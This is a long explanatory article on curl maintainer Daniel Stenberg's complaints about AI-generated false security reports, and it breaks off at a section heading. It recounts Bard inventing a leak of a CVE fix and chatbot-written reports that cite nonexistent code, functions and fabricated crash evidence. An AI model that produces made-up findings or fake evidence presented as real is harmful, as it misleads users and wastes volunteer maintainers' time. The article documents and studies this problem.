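# Daniel Stenberg's public complaints about AI-generated bug reports to curl, from 2023 to the end of its bug bounty in January 2026

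## curl, its bug bounty and the work behind each security report

curl is a free, open-source program for moving data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish developer, has led the project since the 1990s. From April 2019 to January 2026 the project ran a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reports of confirmed security flaws. Starting in January 2024, Stenberg complained in public, and with growing force, that people were using AI tools to produce reports of flaws that did not exist. He came to call these reports "AI slop": security reports, generated by AI, that are false or worthless. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports of any kind.

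The complaints are mostly about labour: who reads the reports, how long the checking takes, and what those people would otherwise be doing.

### The software and its maintainers

The name curl refers to both a command-line tool and a library, libcurl. A programmer types a command with a web address, and the tool fetches or sends the data. Other programs build in libcurl so that they can transfer data without their own transfer code. Most copies of curl are libcurl, inside phones, cars, televisions, printers and game consoles. The project grew out of httpget, a download tool of little more than 100 lines that the Brazilian student Rafael Sagula put online in November 1996. Stenberg took it over, renamed it curl in 1998 and added libcurl in 2000, as he recounts in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026).

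*The state of curl*, a set of slides from May 2026 (Stenberg, 2026), gives an estimate of thirty billion installations. The project acknowledges that this is a guess. Anyone may redistribute curl without telling the maintainers, so download counts can't show the total. The maintainers instead use licence notices, "about" boxes and requests for help, according to the project's page *Users of curl*, which still gives an estimate of more than twenty billion. On either estimate, a serious flaw in libcurl would reach a large share of the world's connected devices.

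No company owns curl, and the project is not a legal entity. Its security team of seven experienced maintainers triages the security reports and also makes the project's main decisions. Stenberg, one of the seven, wrote in his 2026 post *The pressure* that he has worked full time on curl since 2019, typically 50 hours a week. His employer, wolfSSL, sells commercial curl support. The rest of the team do not work on curl full time, he told Kate Holterhoff in an early 2026 interview, *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*. Team membership is a voluntary, unpaid role, Stenberg noted in *The 2026 curl team*, although donations to the project fund some development work by three of the members.

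### How the bounty worked

Before the 2019 bounty, curl had a bounty programme that ended within months. The maintainers also tried using other organisations' bounties, but had little influence over the process. For the 2019 bounty they worked with HackerOne, a company whose website received the reports and tracked each one until the team closed it.

Stenberg (2019), in *curl + hackerone = TRUE*, set out the bounty's terms. A flaw had to be new, confirmed and present in the latest public release. The bounty paid up to 500 dollars for a low-severity flaw, 1,000 for medium, 1,500 for high and 2,000 for critical. Flaws in unreleased code earned nothing, because developers need room to make mistakes there. Stenberg knew that somebody could spot such a flaw, keep quiet until it shipped and then claim the money, but he decided to trust people. He argued for paying researchers because projects compete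 for their limited time, and those that help them earn a living have a better chance of getting it. He would have liked to pay the people who write curl's code and fixes too, but money for bounties was easier to raise.

Donations to curl funded the rewards at first, and these totalled almost 17,000 dollars by September 2021, according to *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program* (Stenberg, 2021). From then on, the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a crowdfunded pool for open-source software that began in 2013 and is run by HackerOne (HackerOne, 2026). Stenberg was sceptical because he remembered an earlier version of the fund paying small sums for two or three curl issues. He was persuaded partly because curl's security team would remain the "sole arbiters" of which reports counted. Once the team had accepted a report, the fund set the reward and paid it.

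The money now came from outside, but a handful of maintainers still read and checked the reports. Rewards also grew, and a medium-severity flaw typically earned 2,500 dollars in 2025, according to the final version of curl's bounty rules. By the time it ended, the bounty had paid more than 100,000 dollars for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

The fund paid only after the project had fixed the flaw and published an account of it, so a false report earned nothing. But people who sent false reports faced no real penalty, and in January 2026 Stenberg named this as part of the problem.

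### One report, from submission to CVE

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team handled security reports in September 2025. The team was then receiving three or four a week and had received almost 600 since 2019.

A reporter submits a suspected problem on curl's HackerOne page, where only the reporter and the security team can read it. A team member replies within the first hour on average. The team then tests the claim and decides whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. This triage takes anything from hours to several days and usually involves several members. If the claim might have merit, they question the reporter and run any code the reporter supplied to reproduce the fault.

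Most reports end there. The team moves bugs that aren't vulnerabilities to the public bug tracker. If a report shows no bug at all, the team can close it as "not applicable", a HackerOne status that slightly lowers the reporter's reputation score.

The small fraction of reports that are confirmed require further work. The team and the reporter first agree on a severity. Curl's vulnerability disclosure policy defines "low", for instance, as a problem that is truly hard or unlikely to be exploited or triggered. They then write a first patch together, partly to make sure that they have understood the flaw. If the flaw is low or medium, the team adds the patch to the public code straight away, without mentioning security, and users get it in the next release, at most eight weeks later. If the flaw is high or critical, the team holds the patch back until about 48 hours before the release. It cannot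 wait longer because curl's whole testing system runs on public code. Only two of the roughly eighty vulnerabilities confirmed in the five or so years before September 2025 were rated high or critical.

Next the team writes an advisory that explains the mistake, the harm it could do, the versions it affects and the exact code changes that introduced and fixed it. Each confirmed vulnerability also gets a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which curl has the authority to assign itself. About a week before the release, the team privately warns the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day it publishes everything, including the original HackerOne report and its discussion. The reporter could claim the bounty only after that.

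The project followed that procedure while the bounty ran. It has since begun to handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from the start, as Stenberg explained in *Scrutinize our assessments* in autumn 2026.

### Why a security report displaces other work

Stenberg wrote in January 2024 that a security issue is always more important than other bugs, so a developer may have to stop fixing something that really annoys users to deal with a new report. If the report turns out to be false, the other fix has been delayed without making curl any safer. The team cannot avoid these delays by ignoring reports that look doubtful, because someone has to read a report to judge whether it has merit.

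Ordinary code contributions are easier to filter than security reports. A proposed change to curl triggers about 200 automated checks, and no maintainer needs to look at it until it passes them. A security report, which argues in prose that the code has a vulnerability, goes straight to a human. Because the claim might be true, the team had to keep it secret and could not ask the wider community for help. Some of the maintainers also sell curl support, and Stenberg has pointed out that those contracts oblige them to provide secure releases.

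### Bug or vulnerability

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to cause harm. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, but it can be hard to decide whether a particular bug is one, even when everyone agrees on what the code does. Stenberg (2022) described one such case in *This busy-loop is not a security issue*.

On 24 March 2022 a HackerOne user reported a fault in how libcurl handled MQTT, a messaging protocol common among small connected devices. If the server closed the connection in the middle of a message, libcurl continued to treat it as open, with data ready to read. It tried to read, got nothing and tried again without a pause, in a "busy-loop" that kept a processor occupied. A malicious server could easily trigger this. The loop would run forever unless it was ended by a time limit, a minimum-speed setting or a stop signal from the application, none of which libcurl sets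 by default.

The reporter called this a denial-of-service vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make a program unusable. Stenberg replied that a hostile server can keep a transfer from ever finishing without any bug, if it stops sending data. Applications need a time limit to protect against that anyway, and the same limit also gets them out of the busy-loop.

His argument is weaker on processor load, since a busy-loop keeps the processor working while a stalled transfer sits idle. He answered that a very fast transfer can keep a processor just as busy, though he granted that such a transfer eventually ends. He thought the loop was highly unlikely to starve anything important on the system of processor time. He called the case difficult and saw the reporter's point, but ruled that this was a "terribly annoying bug" and not a vulnerability. The reporter disagreed. The project fixed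 the bug through its ordinary public process.

Three years later, the team did classify a different endless loop as a vulnerability. A malicious server could trap libcurl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections, in a busy-loop that the application could escape only by killing the process or thread. The advisory, curl's *WebSocket endless loop* (2025), rates the severity as low. The two rulings are consistent if the test is whether a sensibly written application can escape the loop.

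Stenberg argued in 2022 that calling every doubtful case a vulnerability, though it might seem safer, amounts to crying wolf. curl has billions of installations, so every CVE creates work for security teams around the world, who have to handle patches and updates. In 2026 he argued that the project should not impose this work for dangers that exist only in theory.

The team is judging its own code, which may bias its decisions. Its judgement has had only one outside test. In February 2026, after the team had declined to issue a CVE for a bug in the way curl checks website certificates, a reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVEs. The bug mattered only for host names that begin with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE sided with curl in June. Outsiders can also look at other cases, because the project publishes its closed reports. In 2022 it was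 already publishing all of them except the rubbish, and by September 2025 it published them all.

### The record before AI

The confirmed rate is the share of submitted reports that turn out to be vulnerabilities. In the two years to March 2022, Stenberg counted 129 reports, of which the team confirmed 17, or 13%. When he closed the bounty in 2026, he recalled the rate in earlier years as "somewhere north of 15%", slightly above his own count for this period, so roughly one in seven is a fair baseline.

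Most reports were already wrong about having found a vulnerability. Not all of the 112 failures were worthless, since this measure counts a real bug that isn't a vulnerability, like the MQTT one, as a failure. Many were hard to judge, and in several cases the reporter disputed the verdict. But Stenberg called the majority "completely bonkers", and the team could tell fairly quickly. curl received a little over one report a week, about a third of the rate in September 2025.

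The bounty had always attracted what Stenberg called "luck seekers", people who searched the source code for suspicious patterns, or at best ran a basic scanner, and sent in the results without further analysis. He compared their reports to the most stupid kind of spam email. These reports rarely wasted much time.

Writing a report with some substance used to require time spent thinking and testing. Stenberg described this to Holterhoff as a built-in balance, and said that AI had upset it. Someone can now ask a chatbot for a security problem in curl and pass on the answer unchecked, leaving the maintainers with a couple of hours of work. He calls this behaviour AI slop.

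Stenberg does not use the term "slop" for everything that involves AI. An AI-assisted report, one that AI helped to find or write, may be correct, and in autumn 2026 he declined to call accurate reports slop even when they were much too long. The curl team has no test for slop and applies the label by judgement. In January 2026 Stenberg said that reports which were not obvious slop had got worse too. He presumed that AI had also misled the people who wrote them and that they had hidden its involvement better, so any count of slop from the project is a minimum.

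## January 2024: the first complaint and two invented vulnerabilities

On 2 January 2024 Stenberg published *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a blog post about AI-generated bug reports to curl. LLM is short for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the joke is that the abbreviation has no I in it. Stenberg wrote that he could no longer hold back on the subject. He built the post around two false reports from the last three months of 2023.

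According to the post, the project had by then received 415 reports and paid out over $70,000 in bounties. The team had confirmed 64 of the reports (about 15%) as vulnerabilities and classed another 77 as informative, which typically meant an ordinary bug or something similar. The remaining 66% fell into neither category.

Those figures show no sign of an AI problem. Of the reports, 15% were confirmed, slightly more than the 13% in the two years to March 2022, and Stenberg himself wrote that the rate of rubbish had never been a big problem. Two reports out of 415 could hardly have changed it. He was worried about how much time one convincing false report could take, and how many more he expected.

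### The leak that Bard made up

The first report concerned CVE-2023-38545, a real and serious vulnerability. In autumn 2023 the project announced that it would cut its release cycle short to publish version 8.4.0 on 11 October, with a fix for "probably the worst curl security flaw in a long time". Gentoo, a Linux-based operating system, has a copy of the notice in its bug tracker. The notice gave the CVE number, the severity and the fixed version, but the project withheld the details until release day.

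The flaw was a buffer overflow. A program written in C copies data into a block of memory of a certain size, called a buffer, and C does not check that the data fits. If the data is too long, it overwrites whatever the program keeps next to the buffer. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who controls the data can sometimes make the program run code the attacker chose.

*How I made a heap overflow in curl* (Stenberg, 2023) explains how the flaw arose. curl can connect through a SOCKS5 proxy, a server that relays traffic, and can ask the proxy to look up the address for a host name. If the name was too long to pass on, curl was supposed to look up the address itself, and it recorded that decision in a variable. But if the proxy was slow, the function returned and ran again when more data arrived, and each run reset the variable. With the decision overwritten, curl copied the oversized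 name into a buffer that could be too small for it. According to curl's advisory, *CVE-2023-38545*, the bug dated from a rewrite that stopped this code from waiting on the network. Since version 8.4.0, curl returns an error if the name is too long. Jay Satiro reported the flaw, analysed it and wrote the fix, and earned 4,660 dollars, the largest curl bounty until then.

The day before the details of the flaw became public, a HackerOne user called shelldoit (2023) reported that they had leaked, in *Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet*. Shelldoit had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about the CVE number. Bard produced a description of the flaw, the code that fixed it, the number of the code change and the name of its author. Shelldoit took this for information Bard had found online, claimed to have easily written an exploit from it, and told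 the project to remove it from the internet "ASAP".

Bard's version had very little in common with the real flaw:

| | Bard's answer | The real CVE-2023-38545 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | `curl_easy_setopt()`, the function that sets libcurl's options | The handshake with a SOCKS5 proxy |
| What | A number too large for its variable (integer overflow) | A host name too long for its buffer |
| Fix | Check the value of a timeout | Return an error for the long name |
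| Author of the fix | Stenberg | Jay Satiro |

The details Bard got right, such as the version number, were already public. Its code also makes no sense, because one test checks whether a number exceeds the largest value that its type of variable can hold, which is never true. Shelldoit doesn't seem to have edited the answer much, since the words "Use code with caution", apparently a label from Bard's screen, appear in the middle of the report.

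Stenberg concluded that Bard had mixed facts and details from old security issues into something new that had "no connection with reality". He did not say which issues. Code changes for older flaws were indeed on the internet, because the project had published them on purpose.

A leak was plausible in itself. curl usually warns operating system makers about flaws in advance, so people outside the team knew about this one, and its secrecy was in fact breached. Migacz (2023) apologised for the breach on a curl mailing list on 12 October, in *Apology for Breaking CVE-2023-38545 Embargo*. Nothing connects that breach with Bard, but it shows why the team had to read reports like shelldoit's before dismissing them.

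The team could still reject the report just by reading it, because they knew what the real fix looked like and shelldoit had named the tool. Stenberg wrote that this made it easier to see the "craziness" and move on, and that the team spent little time on research. The team closed the report as not applicable.

### The WebSocket overflow

On the morning of 28 December 2023, a user called hackers_ filed *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*. Stenberg had not encountered hackers_ before, but the user had a decent reputation score on HackerOne and had already reported security problems there. The report was neat, detailed and in proper English, and it proposed a fix. Stenberg thought it looked better than the average first report.

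The claim concerned the start of a WebSocket connection, when curl generates a random value, encodes it as text and sends it to the server. hackers_ had noticed that curl copied this text into a buffer with `strcpy`, a C function that doesn't check whether the text fits. hackers_ argued that a value longer than the buffer would overwrite the neighbouring memory and might let an attacker run code, and proposed switching to `strncpy`, which stops at a given length.

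`strcpy` has a bad name among C programmers for this reason, and curl did use it at the line in question. But curl generates the random value itself, always from 16 bytes, so an attacker can't supply a longer one. As text, the value takes up 25 bytes, including the end marker, and the buffer holds 40. curl also checks the length just before the copy and stops if the text wouldn't fit.

The report's instructions for reproducing the fault don't address this. The first step is to send "a crafted request", whose contents the report doesn't specify. The second is to provide a value that exceeds the buffer size, which nobody can do. The third is to observe that the code uses `strcpy` without proper checks, which describes the source code rather than anything that happens when the program runs. hackers_ had found little more than the word `strcpy`, which one of the luck seekers of earlier years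 could have found with a text search.

Stenberg sent his standard first reply, saying the team would investigate. He was fairly relaxed, because the WebSocket code was still experimental and the bounty did not cover it. Nineteen minutes later he had read the code three times and could not find the overflow. He asked hackers_ exactly where and how it would happen.

The answers didn't help. A reader pointed out in the comments under Stenberg's post that one of them began "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager", although hackers_ was supposed to be talking to the triager. People who went through the public log noticed that hackers_ also quoted code that was supposedly from curl but does not exist in it. The replies kept addressing some other user, and when hackers_ had to explain why, the English was no longer fluent. Another commenter guessed that this explanation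 was the only part a human had written.

Stenberg closed the report as not applicable that same afternoon, after repeated questions and what he called "numerous hallucinations". He wrote that the replies had several signs of being generated by an LLM, but that he did not know for sure.

The bounty excluded experimental code, so hackers_ could not have earned anything even if the overflow had been real. Stenberg later argued that money attracted the false reports. This case fits that explanation only if hackers_ either had not read the rules or hoped for an exception.

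### Why a better false report costs more

Under the heading "Better crap is worse", Stenberg argued that a false report that seems to have a point takes longer to reject than a crude one, because somebody has to study the code before concluding that the point is wrong. A maintainer can stop searching once he finds the line that causes an overflow, but if there is no overflow, he has to keep looking until he trusts that he hasn't missed it. In the WebSocket case, Stenberg read the same code three times and then asked the person who had reported the overflow for help. He added that dealing with rubbish also drains a developer's energy.

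The two reports illustrate the argument but don't really test it. The team rejected the Bard report quickly, partly because they already had the true answer to compare it with, and better prose would not have changed that. Losing part of one day is also no great loss for a project of curl's size. The argument becomes serious only when there are many such reports, which Stenberg expected because they had become so easy to produce and send. He compared them to email spam, which also burdens the recipient.

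Replying to Stenberg's Mastodon post about the Bard report, Kurt Seifried recalled a thought experiment from his time at the software company Red Hat, more than ten years earlier, about how an attacker could cause a security team the most work with the least effort. He wrote that LLMs had now made much of what he came up with trivial. He did not think a project could screen reporters with a skills test, because occasionally an unlikely person reports something real, and most people find the risk of missing it unacceptable.

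Several readers of the January post suggested a small charge instead, such as a one-dollar donation with each report, which some wanted to refund to honest reporters. Another reader objected that not everybody can pay. curl would then either lose some useful reports or need a second, free channel, and the project traditionally put as few obstacles as possible in front of contributors.

Stenberg did not accept signs of AI text as proof that a report was false, though filtering by style would have saved time. Many reporters are not fluent in English, and some use AI to translate or phrase what they want to say. He saw nothing wrong with that, since people with limited English can find vulnerabilities too. A report that sounds like a chatbot may still be right, so someone has to check the technical claim. This was fair to honest reporters, but he acknowledged that it was part of the reason a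 well-formed false report takes longer to discard.

Stenberg wanted to be able to ban the people who sent these reports. He thought the reputation they lost from a single "not applicable" verdict was a very weak deterrent. In his post, he first complained that HackerOne had no function for banning a reporter, then added a correction saying that it did and that he had looked in the wrong place. In May 2025 he announced that the project would immediately ban anyone who sent AI slop.

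### What Stenberg predicted

Stenberg strongly suspected that more "LLM generated rubbish" would arrive, and over the next two years it did. But later in 2026 he wrote that slop reports had been practically gone since the spring, and that the team's harder problem was now a high volume of good reports.

He also expected the team to get better at spotting AI text and to start dismissing reports on that basis, which he thought would be unfortunate for people who used AI only for language. By February 2026 he had a list of signs, which he shared in a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the list included too much politeness, titles with every word capitalized, endless bullet points and perfect English. Honest reporters who use translation tools may also submit reports in perfect English.

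Stenberg was more open-minded about using AI to find vulnerabilities than the post's title suggests. He had not yet seen good examples, but he was convinced that tools would appear that worked at least part of the time. He suspected that even an "ever so tiny (intelligent) human check" would make their results much better, and that this would stay true for a long time. In October 2025, after AI-assisted reports had led to real fixes in curl, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted that sentence on his blog to illustrate how much more these tools can do when experienced professionals use them.

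These predictions have no dates or numbers, so they would have been hard to prove wrong. Still, a reader who knew only the angry parts of the post would not have expected the prediction about working tools.

### The rest of 2024

Stenberg later dated the decline in the quality of reports to the second half of 2024. His own list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, fits that date. Its first two entries are the Bard and WebSocket reports, and there is then a gap of about ten months before the third, which HackerOne's rising report numbers place around the start of November 2024. The list includes only reports he judged to be slop, and he notes that it leaves out several other suspicious ones. But a surge in the first half of the year would probably have added some entries.

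The next two entries were also about `strcpy`. *Buffer overflow in strcpy* (rootgh0st, 2024) and *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in strcpy() Leading to Remote Code Execution* (tix01, 2024) start almost identically. Both describe a "classic" buffer overflow in "the program", "triggered by the unsafe use of the strcpy() function". The reports became public less than four weeks apart. Either one person used both accounts, or two people asked a chatbot much the same question.

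Another report arrived on Sunday 8 December. According to heise online's *To the point of burnout*, the sender said they loved curl and apologised in advance in case the report was inaccurate. Stenberg thanked the sender and asked questions, but the answers soon contradicted one another. The team closed the report and marked it as spam, and the sender complained about the treatment, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 13 December 2024. He replied that curl received "AI slop like this regularly and at volume", where in January he had written "crap" and "rubbish", and that he was determined to act swiftly against it. The fifth entry on his list had become public only on 2 December, so by "at volume" he presumably meant to include many reports that he never listed.

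News sites reported his reply that week together with a warning from Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, who helps triage security reports for several open-source projects. At the beginning of December, in *Slop security reports for open source*, Larson (2024) described a rise in poor reports, which he attributed to LLMs, misleading scanner results or reporters who didn't think critically. Like Stenberg, he said such reports take time to refute because they look as if they might be legitimate.

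Larson saw fewer than ten such reports a month, he told The Register for *Python security developer-in-residence decries use of bots that ‘cannot understand code’*. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*, by contrast, described maintainers as drowning. Larson regarded the reports as an early warning, because what happens to Python tends to happen to other projects later. He was most concerned about maintainers who work alone, because they might not know that AI-generated reports are common and could lose a great deal of time before recognising one. Volunteers who waste their time on work they don't enjoy may burn out or give up security work.

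Larson wanted projects to treat low-quality reports as if they were malicious, even, as heise online points out, when the reporter had used AI just to save work. The advice makes sense as a way of saving time, since a maintainer can't see a reporter's motives and the report takes as long to refute either way, but it is hard on honest beginners. He also suggested using puzzles to keep out automated accounts, limiting the number of reports, and publishing the names of people who send AI-generated ones. But he was hesitant to say that more technology would solve the problem. He thought open-source security depended on too few people and needed more trusted contributors and money to employ them.

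Larson asked reporters to have a human check every report before sending it, and to stop using AI to look for vulnerabilities, because "these systems today cannot understand code". Stenberg's January post had not asked people to stop using AI for this. Less than a year after Larson's warning, AI tools were finding real bugs in curl.

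## May 2025: "effectively being DDoSed", the AI question and instant bans

Through 2024, Stenberg dealt with false reports one at a time. In May 2025, he changed the rules for everyone who reported a security problem in curl. He did so because of a report that arrived while he was in Prague for curl up, the project's conference.

### The HTTP/3 report

HackerOne report 3125832, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, is dated Sunday 4 May. In it, evilginx (2025) claimed that a malicious server could corrupt curl's memory, crash the program and perhaps run code on the user's machine.

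HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages. Like its predecessor, HTTP/2, it divides one connection into many streams, typically one per file. In HTTP/2, a client can mark one stream as dependent on another to tell the server what to send first. evilginx described a server that makes streams 3 and 7 depend on each other. Following this loop would supposedly cause one of curl's functions to call itself repeatedly until curl overwrote memory it should not touch.

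The loop in the report could not arise, because the designers of HTTP/3 left stream dependencies out. The idea was not silly, since programs do get stuck on circular references. A year later the project confirmed a real vulnerability in its HTTP/2 dependency code, described in curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026), but that bug was unrelated to loops: curl used memory that it had already released during a reset.

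evilginx supplied everything a maintainer normally has to ask for: setup instructions, a patch for a real Python library called aioquic, a script for the malicious server and a debugger session that showed the crash. The crash occurred in a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so the name looks right. One of the processor's registers contained `0x4141414141414141`, which is the letter A eight times over, and the server script floods curl with As. To an experienced reader, that would suggest that the attacker's data had got into the processor.

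According to Stenberg's slides for his FOSDEM talk in February 2026, the function doesn't exist, the crash doesn't occur, and the debugger session and register contents are made up. The bug report also has smaller signs of fabrication. The patch has the identifier `1a2b3c4`, which looks like a placeholder, no name follows "Prepared by", and the impact summary consists of the figure 1.

The missing function did not settle the matter immediately, because a function can exist in one version of a program and not in another. Security researcher Harry Sintonen wrote in *Why does the #AISlop problem exist at #hackerone* that evilginx, when challenged, referred to older or newer versions of the components and cited code changes that did not exist either. Each answer gave the team more to check. Sintonen thought the curl project could easily spot AI slop. But Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that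 he had been a little inexperienced and had "wasted far too much time" on the report, according to Brockmeier.

Sintonen suspected that evilginx sent such reports because other organisations paid for them, as a bounty can cost less than hiring an expert to check the claim. The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025) includes a comment from the software engineer Randy Clinton, who pointed out that the same account seemed to have earned more than 1,900 dollars from HackerOne customers including Adobe and Starbucks. It is unclear whether the reports they paid for were also false.

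evilginx closed the report and set its status to not applicable, according to Gooding (2025), in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports*. That spared evilginx the usual loss of reputation. The curl project published the report the same day.

### The post

Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, told his email subscribers that he decided enough was enough when the year's sixth slop report arrived that weekend. He wrote on LinkedIn that evilginx's report "really pushed me over the limit". The list of slop reports that Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, reproduced in July includes one about HTTP/2 whose number is only 12 lower than that of evilginx's report, so the two probably arrived within the same hour.

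Stenberg announced his response on Mastodon and LinkedIn. The LinkedIn post went up at 15:43 UTC on Sunday 4 May, according to the timestamp encoded in the number in its web address. Willison (2025) quoted it on his blog on 6 May.

Stenberg wrote, "I'm putting my foot down on this craziness". Everyone who reported a security problem through HackerOne would now have to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Those who said yes could expect to answer a stream of follow-up questions to prove that some actual intelligence was involved. The team would also instantly ban anyone whose report it deemed to be AI slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed", Stenberg wrote, adding that he would charge the senders for the wasted time if he could. He said the project had still not seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

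That last statement is weaker than it sounds. Until that weekend, curl's form had not required reporters to disclose AI use, so someone who used a chatbot well, checked the result and wrote it up in their own words would have looked like any other competent reporter. Stenberg could only say that no report he knew to be AI-assisted had been valid. By the autumn, he knew of at least one that was.

The post appeared on screens 512,000 times, by LinkedIn's count, and Stenberg called it possibly one of his most shared social media posts. It drew more than 250 comments and 600 reposts by 20 May, and Ars Technica, The Register and many others covered it. Some of the coverage simplified the bug report that had prompted the post. heise online's *cURL maintainer*, for example, described it as a report about security problems in a function that curl doesn't have, which is accurate but leaves out the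 elaborate evidence that had made the report time-consuming to reject.

### Six slop reports in eighteen weeks

A distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS, overwhelms a target with requests from many sources. If the word implies a flood, then curl was not under one. In his email of 9 May, Stenberg gave the figures for the year so far:

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 2 | 6% |
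| Ordinary bug | 10 | 31% |
| AI slop | 6 | 19% |
| None of these | 14 | 44% |
| Total | 32 | 100% |

That is fewer than two reports a week, and one slop report every three weeks. He thought some of the others might also be slop, but it was not always easy to tell.

Stenberg also wrote that the team generally spends several hours on every report, though it does not keep track. Even at ten hours each, the six slop reports would have taken sixty hours, a little more than one of his own working weeks, spread over four months and several people. He admitted in the LinkedIn comments that such reports were "still not drowning us", but he did not like the trend.

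The comparison makes more sense as a claim about the effort each report demands. Some denial-of-service attacks need very few requests, because each request takes little effort to send and forces the server to do a lot of work. In the same email, Stenberg wrote that the issue was "not actually about AI", but about how little effort it took to submit a report and how much to dismiss one. He likewise warns in *curl bug-bounty stats* that too many good-looking false reports can cause a denial of service by halting the team's other work.

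"Distributed" also fits, since the reports came from many accounts and blocking one didn't stop the next. The comparison fails on intent, because people who launch a DDoS attack want to do damage, while Stenberg thought that many of the people who sent slop believed they were helping. He kept using the term anyway, in the abstract for his August talk, *AI slop attacks on the curl project* (Stenberg, 2025), and at FOSDEM six months later. At FOSDEM he listed the effects of the "attack" on a project: less other work gets done, the team may reject a real report by mistake, and the maintainers' sleep and mental health suffer.

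The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had also dropped, to less than half of the 15% or so in earlier years. AI slop cannot account for much of the drop, because without the six slop reports the rate would still have been only two out of 26, or 8%. With so few reports, the drop could also be due to chance. At the old rate, 32 reports would yield about five vulnerabilities on average, but two or fewer roughly one time in eight. The figures in early May were a reason to worry about quality but did not yet prove that it had collapsed.

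### The AI guidelines

Stenberg had announced bans for slop before the project had a written policy on AI. On 12 May he told curl's mailing list that it was about time to have one and asked for input on a draft (Stenberg (2025), in *AI guidelines*). Several contributors edited the draft, and he added the result to the project's contribution guide on 15 May (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 16, 2025*).

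The project's published guidelines allow AI. Stenberg wrote that he did not think curl could ban it outright, or that a ban would help the project. Under the guidelines, anyone who asked an AI tool to find problems must disclose this in the report and check that the problem exists and works exactly as the tool described. They should not paste in the tool's text, which is usually too wordy and often contains fabricated details, but "write the report yourself and explain the problem as you have learned it".

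This last piece of advice addresses the imbalance Stenberg complained about. To explain a flaw in their own words, reporters have to understand it first, and in doing so they would catch many of the false claims before the team spent time on them. But the people most likely to follow the advice are those who would have checked their findings anyway.

Two other parts cover code and translation. The project accepts code written with AI's help if it is as clear, documented and tested as any other contribution. As a rule of thumb, if someone can spot that AI helped, the contributor has more work to do. People who write in a foreign language are welcome to use translation tools, but they may want to mention it, because a maintainer could otherwise mistake the robotic tone for slop. Stenberg had foreseen this kind of mistake in January 2024. With instant bans, an honest reporter could now lose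 access to the programme because of it.

Accounts differ on what would get someone banned. OSnews, which Stenberg linked to in his email, covered the story under an incorrect headline about curl banning AI security reports. *Curl vs AI* (2025), Open Source Security's summary of a podcast interview with Stenberg, describes a ban on people who pass off an AI report as human work. In the LinkedIn post the offence was sending what the team deems AI slop, and in the guidelines it is sending "made up fake reports". So under both of the project's own versions, a correct report that AI helped to produce does not lead to a ban, but a false one may, even if the sender disclosed the use of AI.

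The team applied the rule in the same week that the guidelines came out. Four reports arrived that week. One was AI slop, and Stenberg banned its sender at once. The other three took "lots of scrutiny" and were not vulnerabilities either, though two of the four reports led to fixes for related bugs.

### HackerOne's reply

Stenberg also contacted HackerOne. On 9 May he told his subscribers that the company was taking the matter seriously and said it was working on improvements.

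Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and chief technology officer, explained the company's position to The New Stack on 16 May. HackerOne's code of conduct did not prohibit using AI to help write reports, but it did prohibit spam. Rice said HackerOne would treat reports with hallucinated vulnerabilities, or with vague or incorrect technical content, as spam and penalise the senders. Reports had to be clear, accurate and actionable, whatever tool had produced them.

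This is close to curl's own guidelines, which also permit AI and penalize made-up claims. The main difference is that curl wanted reporters to disclose their use of AI and HackerOne did not require it. There is a good argument for Rice's position, since a false report wastes the same amount of time whether a person or an AI wrote it, and the team can check a technical claim more reliably than it can identify an author. Stenberg called such human-made reports "human slop" in July and said that the net effect was the same. But the team had to triage reports before it could judge them by outcome, and it did not have time for that. With disclosure, it would at least have known from the start which reports to distrust.

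Rice also said that the quality of reports was rising across the platform because AI helped researchers to write clearly, especially those who spoke English as a second language. HackerOne had not found widespread evidence of AI hallucinations, though Rice granted that such reports could be "frustratingly difficult to validate". Clear writing is poor evidence of quality here, because clearly written falsehoods were what bothered Stenberg. But Rice may well have been right about the average customer. According to figures HackerOne later gave Stenberg for comparable open-source programmes, curl's report volume had risen sharply over four quarters, while those of Ruby, Node and Rails, three other well-known projects that paid bounties, had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly.

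The curl project had no way to stop bad reports before they reached a maintainer. In August, Patrick Monnerat suggested on the mailing list that the team consider only reports from people with a positive reputation score (Monnerat, 2025, *Re*). Stenberg liked the idea, but HackerOne had no such setting (Stenberg, 2025, *Re*). He did not want to accept reports and then immediately close them because of the sender's score, since he thought that would be disrespectful. He added that HackerOne did not "seem too willing to work with us on this problem".

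HackerOne did eventually build controls of this kind, after curl had ended its bounty. In the second half of 2026 it began to require identity verification from anyone who submits a report to a bounty programme, and it then gave customers more control over who can submit, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Lee, a HackerOne vice president, dates the arrival of AI-driven volume to February 2026 and calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era". That may describe the platform as a whole, but it doesn't fit curl, which gave up its bounty that month because of AI slop.

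### Other remedies people proposed

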